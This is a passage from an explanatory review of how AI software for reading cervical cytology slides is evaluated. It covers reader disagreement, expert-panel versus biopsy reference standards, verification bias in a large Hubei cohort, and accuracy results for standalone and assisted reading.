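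*Accuracy of cervical cytology*, a Norwegian study by Sørbye, Suhrke and colleagues (2017), shows how such disagreement affects accuracy. Four pathologists at three hospitals graded the same 100 slides, which were spread evenly over five results from normal to HSIL. Colleagues had already marked the abnormal cells, so the pathologists didn't have to search for them. Even so, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.45 to 0.58 between pairs of pathologists. One pathologist called 26 slides high-grade (ASC-H or worse) and another called 50. At least one of the four gave a high-grade result on 61 slides, but all four did so on only 17. Three of the pathologists graded the slide from the one woman with cancer as ASC-US.

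Part of this variation comes from different thresholds. The pathologist with the highest sensitivity for CIN2+, 93.8%, had the lowest specificity, 70.6%. But two pathologists from the same laboratory had similar sensitivities (71.9% and 68.8%) and very different specificities (95.6% and 79.4%), which a difference in thresholds can't explain. An "expert" benchmark that averages all four pathologists does not match the performance of any of them.

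Agreement depends heavily on the category. In *Bethesda Interobserver Reproducibility Study-2 (BIRST-2)*, Kurtycz, Staats and colleagues showed 84 images online to 518 readers, mostly cytologists and pathologists, and counted how often the readers' results matched those of an expert panel. The table lists these match rates alongside the kappa for each category in Bao and colleagues' study, which compared AI-assisted with manual reading.

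| Category | Same result as the panel, BIRST-2 | Kappa, AI-assisted v manual, Hubei |
|---|---|---|
| NILM | 74% | 0.93 |
| ASC-US | 62% | 0.87 |
| LSIL | 86% | 0.88 |
| ASC-H | 60% | 0.76 |
| HSIL | 60% | 0.83 |
| Squamous cancer | 63% | – |
| Glandular lesions | 33% | – |

The columns measure different things, but the Hubei figures are strikingly high. In *Inter- and intraobserver agreement in whole-slide digital ThinPrep samples* (2022), 15 expert cytopathologists read 71 negative, ASC-US and LSIL slides on screen. Kappa was 0.29 overall and 0.19 for ASC-US, rising to 0.31 and 0.22 when they learned the women's HPV status. In *ThinPrep® Whole-Slide Digital Images versus Conventional Microscopy*, Puntonen, Bazzon and colleagues (2026) gave 20 such samples to six cytopathologists and found a kappa of 0.32 both on screen and under the microscope. For ASC-US it was 0.00 on screen and 0.04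 under the microscope, so the experts agreed on that category about as often as expected by chance.

Some of the gap arises because those two studies used difficult slides, while most of the Hubei slides were normal. Both sets of Hubei readers also worked in the same laboratory and presumably shared its habits. A program, or a team using one, that agrees with a cytologist far better than other experts do may just have learned how that cytologist reads slides.

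Experts are also inconsistent with themselves. The 15 cytopathologists reached only fair agreement with their own earlier readings. In *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis*, which covered several sample types, two cytopathologists did better, with a kappa of 0.86 between their own screen and microscope diagnoses and about 0.72 with each other. The 0.86 is probably too high, because for some slides the researchers used the original microscope diagnosis instead of a fresh one. Machines can agree closely when the target is well defined, as in HPV testing, where *Clinical Validation of the Onclarity Assay After Assay Migration* found a kappa of 0.96 between two laboratories.

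The effect of the reader's experience is less clear. In *A Deep Learning Model for Cervical Cancer Screening on Liquid-Based Cytology Specimens*, screeners with more than ten years' experience agreed with each other better than newer colleagues did, but the comparison used only ten slides. Kurtycz and colleagues found that the difficulty of the image mattered more than training, certification or experience. A study should report its readers' years of experience, but their measured sensitivity on the same slides is more informative.

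### Expert consensus on the slide

If single experts are unreliable, one remedy is to ask several and treat their joint answer as the truth. This removes individual slips and suits questions about the slide itself, such as whether the cells meet the Bethesda criteria for LSIL. It also works on archived slides from women who were never followed up. The study behind the US authorisation of Genius used such a panel. In its guidance, FDA accepts standards set by experts as long as they are set independently of the new test's results, ideally before any samples are collected.

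When an expert panel sets the reference standard, no program can score higher than the panel. If the panel misses an abnormal cell and the program finds it, the finding counts as a false positive. A study with this standard therefore cannot show that software detects more than experts do.

Bao and colleagues asked two cytologists to re-examine the slides of 23 women whom manual readers had called normal but whose biopsies showed CIN2+. Both cytologists again called 15 of them normal. AI-assisted reading had classed 22 of the 23 as ASC-US, on slides with fewer than three of the relevant cells. A consensus standard would have counted most of those readings as mistakes. However, the biopsies do not prove that the software recognised the disease, because AI-assisted reading gave ASC-US to 2,569 women whom manual readers called normal, and some of them would have had CIN2+ by chance.

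Human readers can also be more accurate than a consensus. *Interobserver variability and accuracy of p16/Ki-67 dual immunocytochemical staining* tested a stain for two proteins that appear together in precancerous cells. After extra training, one laboratory had higher sensitivity and specificity for CIN2+ than the consensus that participants had reached in discussion with an expert.

In some studies, the panel reviews only the slides on which the program and the cytologist disagree, and investigators then correct the results. FDA rejects this practice, known as discrepant resolution. In its example, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 people. Investigators check the other nine and revise the table, which raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The revision can only raise agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Even settling the disagreements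 by coin toss would raise it. Both methods are also wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agree, and the check misses these errors because it covers only disagreements.

### Biopsy

Biopsy is the better standard for most claims about screening, for two reasons. It is closer to what matters to the woman, since it shows whether she has a lesion that needs treatment. When both are judged against biopsy, the software can also score higher than the cytologist.

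Histology is far from a perfect reference standard. Stoler and Schiffman found that pathologists agreed no better on biopsies than on cytology slides. Kappa was 0.46 for 2,237 biopsies and 0.49 for 535 larger specimens removed with a wire loop. Disagreement was greatest for the less severe lesions, which is a reason to report CIN3+ as well as CIN2+, even though fewer cases meet the CIN3+ threshold.

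The examiner also has to take the biopsy from the right place. In *The Value of Four-Quadrant Cervical Biopsy in Women with Different Colposcopic Impressions*, biopsies aimed at visible lesions found 60 of 118 high-grade lesions. Another 27 were found only because doctors sampled all four quarters of the cervix in women whose colposcopy was normal or inadequate. In many studies, such women have no biopsy. Three of the 11 studies in *Accuracy of colposcopy to triage HPV-positive women in cervical cancer screening* had incomplete follow-up of women with a normal colposcopy, and the reviewers had to count those without a biopsy as healthy.

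When colposcopy misses a lesion that the program flagged, the program's correct flag is again counted as a false positive. If such errors affect both methods equally, they distort the comparison less than they distort the absolute figures. But they may not affect both equally, because an examiner who knows that the cytologist reported HSIL will probably search harder and take more biopsies, which makes the cytologist look better. ATHENA avoided this by hiding the test results from the examiner until the colposcopy was over.

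### Follow-up for later disease

Follow-up can reveal disease that both the slide readers and the colposcopist missed. In *Primary cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus*, Wright, Stoler and colleagues (2015) followed the ATHENA women for three years and found that those with a negative HPV test at the start had half the risk of CIN3+ of those with negative cytology. That later risk is the most relevant measure for a woman with a normal result.

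Follow-up cannot cleanly separate missed lesions from new ones, because a lesion found in year three may not have existed in year one. Longer follow-up finds more of the slow-growing lesions but also detects more new ones. Once a doctor removes a CIN2 lesion, nobody can learn whether it would have gone away by itself. Some women also drop out, and those who return have another imperfect test. By the time three-year results are available, the manufacturer may have changed its software twice.

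### The Hubei cohort and verification bias

Each of these standards also fails if researchers apply it to only some of the women, a problem called verification bias. Bao and colleagues' study shows how much difference this bias can make.

AI-assisted reading covered 701,301 women in 2017 and 2018. It produced 34,738 abnormal results, 23,157 unsatisfactory ones and, by subtraction, about 643,000 normal ones. Cytologists who did not know those results then re-read all the abnormal slides and a random 63,811 of the normal ones, roughly 10%. The two readings gave the same grade for 94.7% of these 98,549 women. Biopsies found CIN2+ in 1,088 of them, of whom AI-assisted reading had called one normal and the cytologists 23.

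Technicians produced part of the "AI" result here. Landing, which developed the software, employed both these technicians and the five cytologists in the manual arm, and several of the study's authors had Landing affiliations. Landing's laboratory also processed the biopsies, although six pathologists from university hospitals reviewed them. The company's involvement in both arms does not prove bias, but it means that the software was not compared with independent readers. *Cervical cancer screening aided by artificial intelligence, China* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is a later account of the same programme and also lists Landing institutes among its affiliations.

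The protocol offered colposcopy to women graded LSIL or worse on either reading, and to nobody whom both readings called normal. The published tables make it possible to work out how many women in each group had a biopsy:

| AI-assisted result | Women read twice | Had a biopsy | Share | CIN2+ found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILM | 63,811 | 24 | 0.04% | 1 |
| ASC-US | 23,933 | 2,100 | 9% | 107 |
| LSIL | 8,438 | 3,542 | 42% | 537 |
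| ASC-H | 1,431 | 599 | 42% | 207 |
| HSIL | 936 | 432 | 46% | 236 |

Only 24 women with a normal AI-assisted result had a biopsy, compared with 254 women whose slides the cytologists called normal. Biopsies therefore had far fewer chances to reveal disease that AI-assisted reading had missed.

The simplest correction accounts for re-reading only 10% of the normal slides. Each re-read slide represents about ten in the programme, so the single miss becomes about ten, and sensitivity with ASC-US as the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99.1%. This assumes that the 10% were a random sample and that the woman with the missed lesion represents only women whose slides were never re-read. Even then, the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one case. The 95% confidence interval around a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the weighted number of misses could be anything from about zero to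 56.

The correction also ignores who had a biopsy. *Validation of Cervical Cancer Screening Methods in HIV Positive Women from Johannesburg* explains that standard corrections for verification bias are valid only if, among women with the same test results, those sent for colposcopy resemble those who were not. Of the 643,000 women with a normal result, only 24 had a biopsy, and doctors presumably had some reason for taking those biopsies. Treating those 24 women as typical leads to the absurd estimate that the software missed about 27,000 cases.

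The assumption is easier to defend for abnormal results. If each grade's CIN2+ rate applies to every woman with that grade, and ten cases were missed among women with normal results, sensitivity at the LSIL threshold falls from the published 90.1% to about 65%. Most of the drop comes from women with ASC-US, 91% of whom had no biopsy. The true sensitivity may be higher than 65% if doctors chose the riskier women for biopsy.

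A more awkward problem is that the software's one miss also appears to be one of the cytologists' 23. The readers agreed that 63,233 women were normal, and the accuracy calculation treats 63,209 of them as healthy without a biopsy. The difference of 24 matches the number of women with a normal AI-assisted result who had a biopsy, which suggests that all 24 were normal on both readings. Of the cytologists' 23 misses, 22 had an AI-assisted result of ASC-US. The cytologists called no slide normal that had a higher AI-assisted grade, so the remaining woman must have been normal on both readings. Weighting her by ten raises the cytologists' misses from 23 to about 32 and those of AI-assisted reading from one to ten.

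If these inferences are right, there are no biopsy results for the 578 women whom AI-assisted reading called normal and the cytologists called abnormal, although 65 of them had ASC-H or LSIL and should have gone to colposcopy. Only this group could contain disease that the cytologists found and AI-assisted reading missed, so with ASC-US as the threshold, the comparison could not have favoured the cytologists.

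A few cases among the 578 would change the result. Among the 2,569 women whom only AI-assisted reading classified as abnormal, biopsies found 22 cases, a rate of 0.9%. The same rate among the 578 would mean five cases, or about 50 across the programme. Even three would mean about 30, enough to eliminate the software's lead.

The 63,209 women counted as healthy represent about 637,000 in the programme, and nobody knows how many of them had CIN2+ that neither reading detected. The table varies only that number and holds the weighted counts above fixed.

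| CIN2+ per 1,000 women normal on both readings | Undetected cases | Sensitivity, AI-assisted | Sensitivity, cytologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 1 | 637 | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 1,274 | 45.8% | 44.9% |

Two per 1,000 is plausible, since it was the three-year risk of CIN2+ after a negative HPV test in the large Chinese comparison of screening strategies. The ratio between the two sensitivities is the same in every row, so some researchers report only relative sensitivity when they have not checked the double negatives. The absolute sensitivities depend almost entirely on the disease rate among the double negatives, which the study did not measure. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* points out that true and false positive rates cannot be estimated when nobody who tests negative on both methods receives the reference standard.

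Statistical corrections cannot fix such data. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* used simulations to show that the standard corrections fail when there are few false negatives, and the Hubei study has only one. *Comparative accuracy of cervical cancer screening strategies in healthy asymptomatic women* notes that a correction can even shift an estimate in the wrong direction.

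The remedy is to biopsy some women with two negative readings. In a Swiss study, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, 502 of 12,508 women who were negative on both HPV testing and cytology had a biopsy, as did 1,031 of the 1,334 who were positive on either. But random sampling alone is inefficient, because if two in 1,000 women with two negative readings have CIN2+, 500 biopsies will find one case on average.

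ATHENA added an HPV test, which detects most of the cases that slide readers miss. Every woman aged 25 or over with a positive HPV test was due for colposcopy whatever her slide showed, and so was a random sample of women negative on both HPV and cytology. *Performance of carcinogenic human papillomavirus (HPV) testing and HPV16 or HPV18 genotyping* (2011) reports 274 cases of CIN3+, of which cytology had flagged 146 (53%). If doctors had examined only the women with abnormal slides, they would have found only those 146 cases, and cytology's sensitivity would have appeared to be 100%.

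## Results for software reading alone

A program that reads slides alone is easier to evaluate than the mix of software and technicians in the Hubei comparison, but its balance between missed disease and false alarms depends entirely on its cut-off.

### Similar sensitivity with many more false alarms

Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection*, trained a program on slides from 17,397 women and tested it on another 10,826. In one part of the test, carried out in organised community screening, they compared the program with senior cytopathologists. The table applies the results to 10,000 women of whom 137 have the disease, the same rate as in the earlier examples.

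| | Software alone | Senior cytopathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Diseased women found, of 137 | 120 | 117 |
| False positives, of 9,863 | 1,667 | 976 |
| Positive predictive value | 6.7% | 10.7% |

The program would find about three more women with disease and raise about 690 more false alarms, which is more than 200 for each extra woman found. If every positive result led to colposcopy, clinics would see about 1,790 women instead of 1,090. The program therefore matched the experts on sensitivity but not on specificity, where its seven-point loss is well outside the two-point margin in the sample claim given earlier.

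Even the gain of three women is doubtful. The two sensitivities are consistent with a group of only 41 diseased women, of whom the program found 36 and the cytopathologists 35. Larger groups could round to the same percentages, but with 41 women the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity would run from 74% to 95%. The estimated loss of specificity is probably more reliable, because screening includes far more healthy women than diseased ones.

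Some of the difference may only reflect the choice of cut-off. A higher cut-off would have raised the program's specificity to the cytopathologists' 90.1% but lowered its sensitivity by an amount that can't be worked out from these figures. Discarding the program's positives at random until the specificities matched would leave a sensitivity of 51%, and raising the cut-off should do better than that. At equal specificity, the program's sensitivity is therefore between 51% and 88%, which could be much worse than the cytopathologists' or slightly better.

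An earlier study of women with HPV, Xue (2023), *Assessing artificial intelligence enabled liquid‐based cytology for triaging HPV‐positive women*, had a different result. It compared software with cytologists in 489 women, using biopsy as the reference standard. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026), the software's sensitivity for CIN2+ was similar to the cytologists', its specificity was significantly higher, and referrals to colposcopy fell by 9.4 percentage points, or about 46 of the 489 women. If the cytologists knew that the women had HPV, they may have been more likely to call a slide abnormal, as Rebolj found in England. The mix of slides was also different. A program that does better or worse than cytologists in one group of women may not do so in another.

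Stanek-Widera and colleagues also describe a program for women whose slides cytologists had already graded ASC-US. Its sensitivity for CIN2+ was 92.9% and its specificity 49.7%, compared with 89.3% and 34.3% for an HPV test. The HPV test is the natural comparison because an ASC-US grade means the cytologist could not decide. Among 1,000 such women without CIN2+, the program would flag 503 and the HPV test 657.

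*Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* introduced an older system, AICCS, in 2024. On prospectively collected slides, AICCS had a sensitivity of 94.6%, a specificity of 89.0% and an AUC of 0.947. Its developers built it largely to assign cytology grades, so these figures don't show that it was more accurate than the program Xue and colleagues tested a year later.

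### The tomography system at four centres

Nitta and colleagues tested their tomography system on 1,124 liquid-based slides from four Japanese centres, likewise using routine cytology reports as the main reference. In the table, LSIL+ means LSIL, ASC-H, HSIL or squamous cancer, and HSIL+ means HSIL or squamous cancer.

| Centre | Slides | AUC, LSIL+ | AUC, HSIL+ | Part in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
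| Cancer Institute Hospital | 318 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Supplied the original training slides |
| University of Tsukuba Hospital | 222 | 0.90 | 0.97 | None |
| Kaetsu community screening centre | 385 | 0.86 | 0.94 | Prompted a revision and supplied 14 training slides |
| Juntendo University Urayasu Hospital | 199 | 0.91 | 0.89 | None |

The lowest AUC was 0.86, which means the software would rank a negative slide above a positive one in about one in seven such pairs. This result came from the community centre, whose patients are the closest to an ordinary screening population. Before that test, the team had added navicular cells to the classifier because of false positives at the centre. The 14 training slides were separate from the test slides, but the developers had already seen what kind of mistakes the software made there.

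The software read the cancer hospital's slides twice, first with the original classifier and then with the revised one. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.91 for LSIL+ and from 0.89 to 0.91 for HSIL+. Tsukuba and Juntendo provide a more independent test because neither contributed to training or to the revision. They had the highest and lowest AUCs for HSIL+, but with only about 200 slides from each, chance could explain much of the difference.

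Removing difficult slides raised all of these AUCs. Nitta and colleagues excluded ASC-US slides when they measured detection of LSIL+, and ASC-H slides when they measured detection of HSIL+. In their first analysis of the cancer hospital's slides, excluding ASC-US removed 72 of 318. One reason to exclude ASC-US is that the cytology report doesn't establish whether the slide should count as positive. But a laboratory can't leave such slides out, and experts disagree about them more than about most others.

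The comparison with human readers used a different reference standard, the woman's HPV test. HPV results were available for 814 slides, of which 473 (58%) were from women with HPV. The sample therefore differs greatly from ordinary screening, where about one woman in ten tests positive.

HPV status is independent of both the cytologist and the software, which is an advantage over using the cytology report, but cytologists aren't trying to detect the virus. In the earlier two-by-two table, only 123 of the 981 women with a positive HPV test had CIN2+, so a reader who flagged every woman with CIN2+ and nobody else would have a sensitivity for HPV of 12.5%. Software that picks up slight, harmless signs of infection would score far higher on this measure without finding any more precancer.

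Even so, the results were mixed. Nitta and colleagues compared the software with cytologists at two thresholds for a positive result, adjusting the software's cut-off to match the cytologists' specificity and then their sensitivity. The software did better than the cytologists when ASC-US counted as positive (P = 0.034) and worse when only LSIL or higher did (P < 0.001). At the cancer hospital, where cytology and HPV testing took place on the same day, the software did better at the first threshold (P = 0.002) and did not differ significantly from the cytologists at the second, though with 266 slides this is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

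The adjustment is reasonable for comparing a curve with a single point, but it gave the software a cut-off chosen from the test results.

### "Clinical-grade" and "autonomous"

Nitta and colleagues call their system "autonomous", which is partly accurate. The scanner and networks count the abnormal cells on a glass slide without anyone choosing a field of view or confirming a cell. To decide whether to recall a woman, a laboratory also needs a slide-level cut-off, but the study explores a range of cell counts without testing one fixed in advance. A working system would also have to deal with unsatisfactory slides and glandular disease. In the paper's workflow, a cytologist still receives the images and counts.

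The term "clinical-grade" is harder to defend. It has no agreed definition, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the system is accurate enough to guide care. The study has no biopsies, so it can't show how many women with CIN2+ or CIN3+ the software would miss. An AUC also doesn't show how many women a laboratory would refer. Nitta and colleagues write that "further development and validation are needed".

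The study makes a good case that the software can rank slides by severity at hospitals where it was never trained, which is the first thing a triage tool must do. Nitta works at CYBO, the company that holds the slide images. The images are not public, but the team has released per-slide measurements that others can use to recompute the published figures.

### Why dual staining suits automation

Other researchers have avoided part of the difficulty by switching to dual staining, which marks two proteins, p16 and Ki-67. As *Clinical and Virological Profiles Associated with CINTEC® PLUS Positivity* explains, p16 normally restrains cell division, while Ki-67 is present in dividing cells and absent in resting ones. A healthy cell should therefore rarely have a lot of both. But E7, a protein made by high-risk HPV, disables Rb, a protein that normally holds back division. The cell then keeps dividing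 and makes more and more p16, which fails to stop it. Finding both proteins in the same cell is thus a sign that HPV has disrupted the controls on division.

*ZNF582 hypermethylation as a highly specific biomarker for triage of high-grade cervical* used a commercial kit that stains p16 brown and Ki-67 red, against the blue of haematoxylin. A reader looks for cells with both colours. In that study, slides with fewer than 5,000 squamous cells counted as inadequate unless they contained a double-stained cell, which made them positive.

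A program reading Pap-stained slides has to weigh several features of each nucleus and choose among several grades. On a dual-stained slide, it only has to decide whether brown and red occur in the same cell, which requires less optical detail. Lahrmann, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Automation Gap*, scanned slides at 20× magnification, while Nitta and colleagues recorded 40 layers to keep nuclei in focus. Training images are also easier to label when there are only two possible answers.

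Lahrmann and colleagues' program, Cytoreader-V2, classified 97.2% of 11,086 small image tiles correctly. Its accuracy for CIN3+ on whole slides was much lower, and they argue that a more complex network would not help much. This seems right, because better image analysis can't correct errors that come from the stain or the sample. The program already recognises double-stained cells well, but many women who have such cells don't have CIN3+, and some women with CIN3+ have no such cells on the slide.

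### Cytoreader-V2 in women with HPV

Cytoreader-V2 cuts a SurePath slide into 8,000 to 10,000 tiles and a ThinPrep slide into 18,000 to 30,000. A first network picks the 30 tiles most likely to contain a double-stained cell. The program then makes 57 altered versions of each of these tiles, for instance by rotating or blurring it, and passes every version through 30 networks, which gives 1,710 scores per tile. A tile counts as positive if its average score exceeds 50% and its scores don't vary too much. Two positive tiles make the slide positive.

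The main test used SurePath slides from 3,095 women in a screening programme at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. Biopsies showed CIN3+ in 218 of the women. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Cytoreader-V2 | Manual dual-stain reading | Pap cytology, ASC-US or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CIN3+ | 87.2% | 89.9% | 85.8% |
| Specificity | 57.8% | 52.6% | 41.9% |
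| CIN3+ missed, of 218 | 28 | 22 | 31 |
| False positives, of 2,877 | 1,214 | 1,364 | 1,672 |

Compared with manual reading of the same stain, the software missed six more women with CIN3+ and raised about 150 fewer false alarms. The trade-off was the opposite in Xue and colleagues' community screening. Lahrmann and colleagues call the sensitivities equal, but the data are too few to be sure.

The uncertainty in the difference depends on whether the two methods missed the same women. If the software missed all 22 women whom manual readers missed, plus six others, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of sensitivity would run from about 0.6 to 4.9 points, just inside a five-point margin. If the two methods missed entirely different women, the interval would run from a loss of nine points to a gain of nearly four.

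The software did better than Pap cytology on both measures, but most of the improvement came from the stain. Manual dual-stain reading was already 10.7 percentage points more specific than Pap cytology, and the software added another 5.2. Other research also supports the stain. Wentzensen and Cheung (2026) studied 9,645 women with HPV at Kaiser Permanente. Among women with HPV16, the risk was 7.5% for those with normal cytology and 2.9% for those with a negative dual stain, according to the summary published by cancer.fr (2026). A laboratory with enough human readers could get much of Cytoreader's advantage over Pap cytology by changing only the stain.

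A smaller test used ThinPrep slides from 409 women already referred for colposcopy. The software's sensitivity for CIN3+ was 95.7%, compared with 89.4% for manual dual-stain reading, and its specificity was 44.4%, compared with about 35%. Lahrmann and colleagues report 53 women with CIN3+, but their sensitivity figures fit a total of 47, of whom the software found 45 and the manual readers 42. A difference of three women could easily be due to chance.

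Pap cytology had the highest sensitivity in that group, 97.8%, but a specificity of only 22.3%. Neither figure is surprising, because the women had cytology before colposcopy, and those with CIN3+ and a normal Pap result were unlikely to be in the study. The group is therefore suitable for comparing software with manual reading of the dual stain, but not for comparing either with Pap cytology.

### The choice of settings

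A separate team working with US National Cancer Institute data scored both tests, and the developers did not know which women had disease. This guards against one kind of bias but not against bias in the choice of cut-off, because Lahrmann and colleagues present results for 18 combinations of settings for the full program before naming the one they consider best. Across the 18, sensitivity in the Kaiser women ranged from 82.1% to 93.1% and specificity from 70.5% down to 39.1%.

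Choosing a setting from such a list after the fact usually makes a program look better than it is, but the effect was probably small here, because the team passed over a setting with better results. A stricter limit on how much a tile's scores may vary, with a lower threshold for the average, would have given a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 61.8% in the Kaiser women. In the referred women, that setting had the same sensitivity as the chosen one and a specificity of 47.1%.

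A second weakness is that the women in the test may already have been used to test an earlier version of the program. Stanek-Widera and colleagues report that an earlier version had a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 61.5% on SurePath slides, and they give a referral rate of 60.1% for Pap cytology. The Kaiser figures above imply the same referral rate, and 88.1% corresponds to 192 of 218. The two versions were probably tested on the same women, and if so, the newer one was slightly worse on both measures.

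Cytoreader-V2 has two advantages over the earlier version. It uses one classifier for both ThinPrep and SurePath slides, which previously needed separate ones, and it is less sensitive to small changes in an image. When the team rotated, blurred or brightened tiles with double-stained cells, 95.0% of the new version's results remained stable, compared with 67.3% for the old one. But when a team tests successive versions on the same women, what it learns from one round can influence the next, even if no test slide is used for training.

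### A test with the settings locked

A test of the next version, Cytoreader-Fusion, removes most of these doubts. In *An artificial intelligence system for human papillomavirus-positive dual stain cervical cancer screening*, Xi (2026) attributes the work to Lahrmann and colleagues and describes the study as retrospective. In *AI Automates Cervical Cancer Triage Across Screening Platforms*, Yesil (2026) reports that the team trained the program on 1,919 cases, the same number as for Cytoreader-V2, and evaluated it on 9,006 cases in four cohorts. The team locked the program before testing it on the main external cohort of 4,996 cases, and did not change the networks or the cut-off.

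Sensitivity for CIN3+ was 88.3% and specificity 54.4%. The sensitivity is within about a point of Cytoreader-V2's in the Kaiser women, which suggests that the choice of settings had not inflated the earlier figure much. The specificity is 3.4 points lower, which could be due to a different mix of women or slight inflation of the earlier result.

A specificity of 54.4% is still modest. If CIN3+ were as common as in the Kaiser group, about 70 of every 1,000 women with HPV would have it. The program would find 62 of them and also flag 424 women without it. Yesil points out that laboratories would have to weigh this against the number of colposcopies they can provide. Pap cytology would flag more women without CIN3+, about 540 on the Kaiser figures.

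The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the program's result. Yesil lists what this leaves unmeasured, including time to diagnosis, referral efficiency and staff workload. The results also apply only to dual-stained slides from women with HPV, so they are of little help in judging how well a program can read an ordinary Pap-stained slide.

### Risk of bias across the published studies

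Stanek-Widera and colleagues review the wider literature and describe the evidence as heterogeneous. Many of the studies they discuss took place at a single centre and used stored slides, and few had external validation. They call for larger and more diverse datasets, prospective tests and a formal appraisal of study quality. Their article is a narrative review that selected studies through expertise and a targeted search, so it can't provide that appraisal or an unbiased average of accuracy.

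The mixture of reference standards would make any average hard to interpret. In one study from the review, Holmström and colleagues tested a program for clinics with few resources. It detected abnormal-looking cells with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 and sensitivities of 95.7% to 100%, depending on the reference standard. The review lists these results alongside sensitivities of 88% to 93% for biopsy-confirmed disease. Ranking the programs by sensitivity would put the Holmström program first, even though abnormal-looking cells are an easier target than biopsy-confirmed disease.

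Systematic reviewers usually assess such studies with QUADAS-2, a checklist for research on diagnostic accuracy. It covers how researchers selected the patients, whether they fixed the test's threshold in advance, whether the reference standard was sound, and whether every patient received it. A study can meet some of these criteria but not others. Nitta and colleagues withheld the cytology and HPV results from their software but excluded the doubtful slides, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. The Cytoreader-V2 study had a biopsy-based reference standard but no threshold fixed in advance.

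Women in the Cytoreader-V2 studies also had routine follow-up, which may have missed some lesions that the software flagged, so that these were counted as false positives. This verification bias could have made the software look less accurate than it was.

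## Results for cytologists reading with software

Software that raises too many false alarms to be used alone may still be useful if a cytologist can reject them. A cytologist may also notice abnormal cells that the software missed. How often cytologists make these corrections depends on when they see the software's findings and how much of the slide they still examine.

### Three ways to divide the work

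In concurrent reading, the cytologist sees the software's findings from the start. *Cervical cytology screening facilitated by an artificial intelligence microscope* describes a device that highlights possibly abnormal cells in the eyepiece. At low magnification it only marks cells as suspicious, and at higher magnification it adds a Bethesda category. The cytologist still moves across the slide and can stop at an unmarked cell.

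A gallery replaces most of that search, though the cytologist can usually open the full image. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe assisted screening in which a slide gets a full manual review only if the selected regions look abnormal. If all the abnormal cells lie outside those regions, the slide is classified as negative.

Judging cells in a gallery also takes practice. BAC (2024), a presentation to the British Association for Cytopathology, describes a two-day course with 155 cases for staff about to use Genius. The staff reported a definite learning curve, especially with groups of metaplastic cells (immature squamous cells that grow where gland cells used to be). A delay between the course and the start of the study made them less confident.

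In second reading, the cytologist reads the slide unaided before seeing what the software found. This can reveal cells they overlooked, and they lose none of their own findings unless they change a correct answer.

In triage, the software scores every slide first, and those that seem normal get a brief check or no human reading. The cytologist is then unlikely to see the slides where the software missed disease, just as the pathologist in manual screening is unlikely to see those where the cytologist missed it.

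### Comparing the three modes

*Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared all three modes with unaided reading. In a randomised four-way crossover, 108 certified cytopathologists of varying experience read 1,620 stored slides. The table adds the reported gains to the unaided figures, assuming the gains are in percentage points.

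| Mode | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 66.2% | 72.5% | 200 seconds |
| Second reading | 86.4% | 85.7% | 235 seconds |
| Concurrent | 83.5% | 83.3% | 53 seconds |
| Triage | 82.9% | 94.8% | 130 seconds |

Sensitivity differed by only 3.5 points between the three assisted modes, so the choice between them depends mostly on time and false alarms. Second reading was slower than unaided reading because the cytopathologist did all the usual work and then looked at the software's results. Concurrent reading took less than a quarter as long but missed about three more of every 100 abnormal slides. Triage probably had the highest specificity because a reader cannot raise a false alarm on a slide the software has already cleared.

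The cytopathologists preferred concurrent reading, although triage scored highest when they rated the modes. More than 90% agreed that the software was useful for improving their confidence, but this is not evidence that the confidence was justified.

Without the software, the readers called more than a quarter of the normal slides abnormal, which is poor for certified readers. The senior cytopathologists in *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* did much better, though the slides and the reference standard may have differed. Because the readers here had so much room to improve, a laboratory with stronger readers should expect smaller gains than those in the table.

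### The 2026 crossover trial

Xue has since tested assisted reading in a randomised crossover trial (registration ChiCTR2300078722) with slides from 1,920 women having routine liquid-based cytology. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read one group of slides with the software and the other under a microscope, then swapped after a four-week washout meant to let them forget the slides.

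ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports that the women in the trial attended four Chinese centres between April and September 2023. The reference standard was the consensus of two senior cytopathologists, with a third to settle disagreements, and did not include biopsies. The trial also tested the software alone.

| | Manual | With software | Software alone |
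|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.3% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 85.1% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| AUC | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Median reading time | 175 seconds | 31 seconds | – |

Unlike the Hubei study, this trial had margins fixed in advance. To count as superior, assisted reading had to improve sensitivity by more than five percentage points. The gain was 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 21.1, so even the lower bound was above the margin. For specificity, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.8, within the allowed loss of five points.

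The widths of the two intervals are about as expected for 280 abnormal and 1,640 normal slides. Based on those counts, readers using the software found about 40 more abnormal slides and raised about 20 fewer false alarms. This is a large improvement, and the readers also saved more than two minutes per slide.

The software alone would have found about 17 more abnormal slides than the readers found with its help. If it used the same cut-off in both cases, the readers must have called at least 6% of the abnormal slides normal after the software had flagged them. They also removed about 40 of its false alarms. According to ReachMD, the abnormal slides that the software missed on its own were all less serious than HSIL.

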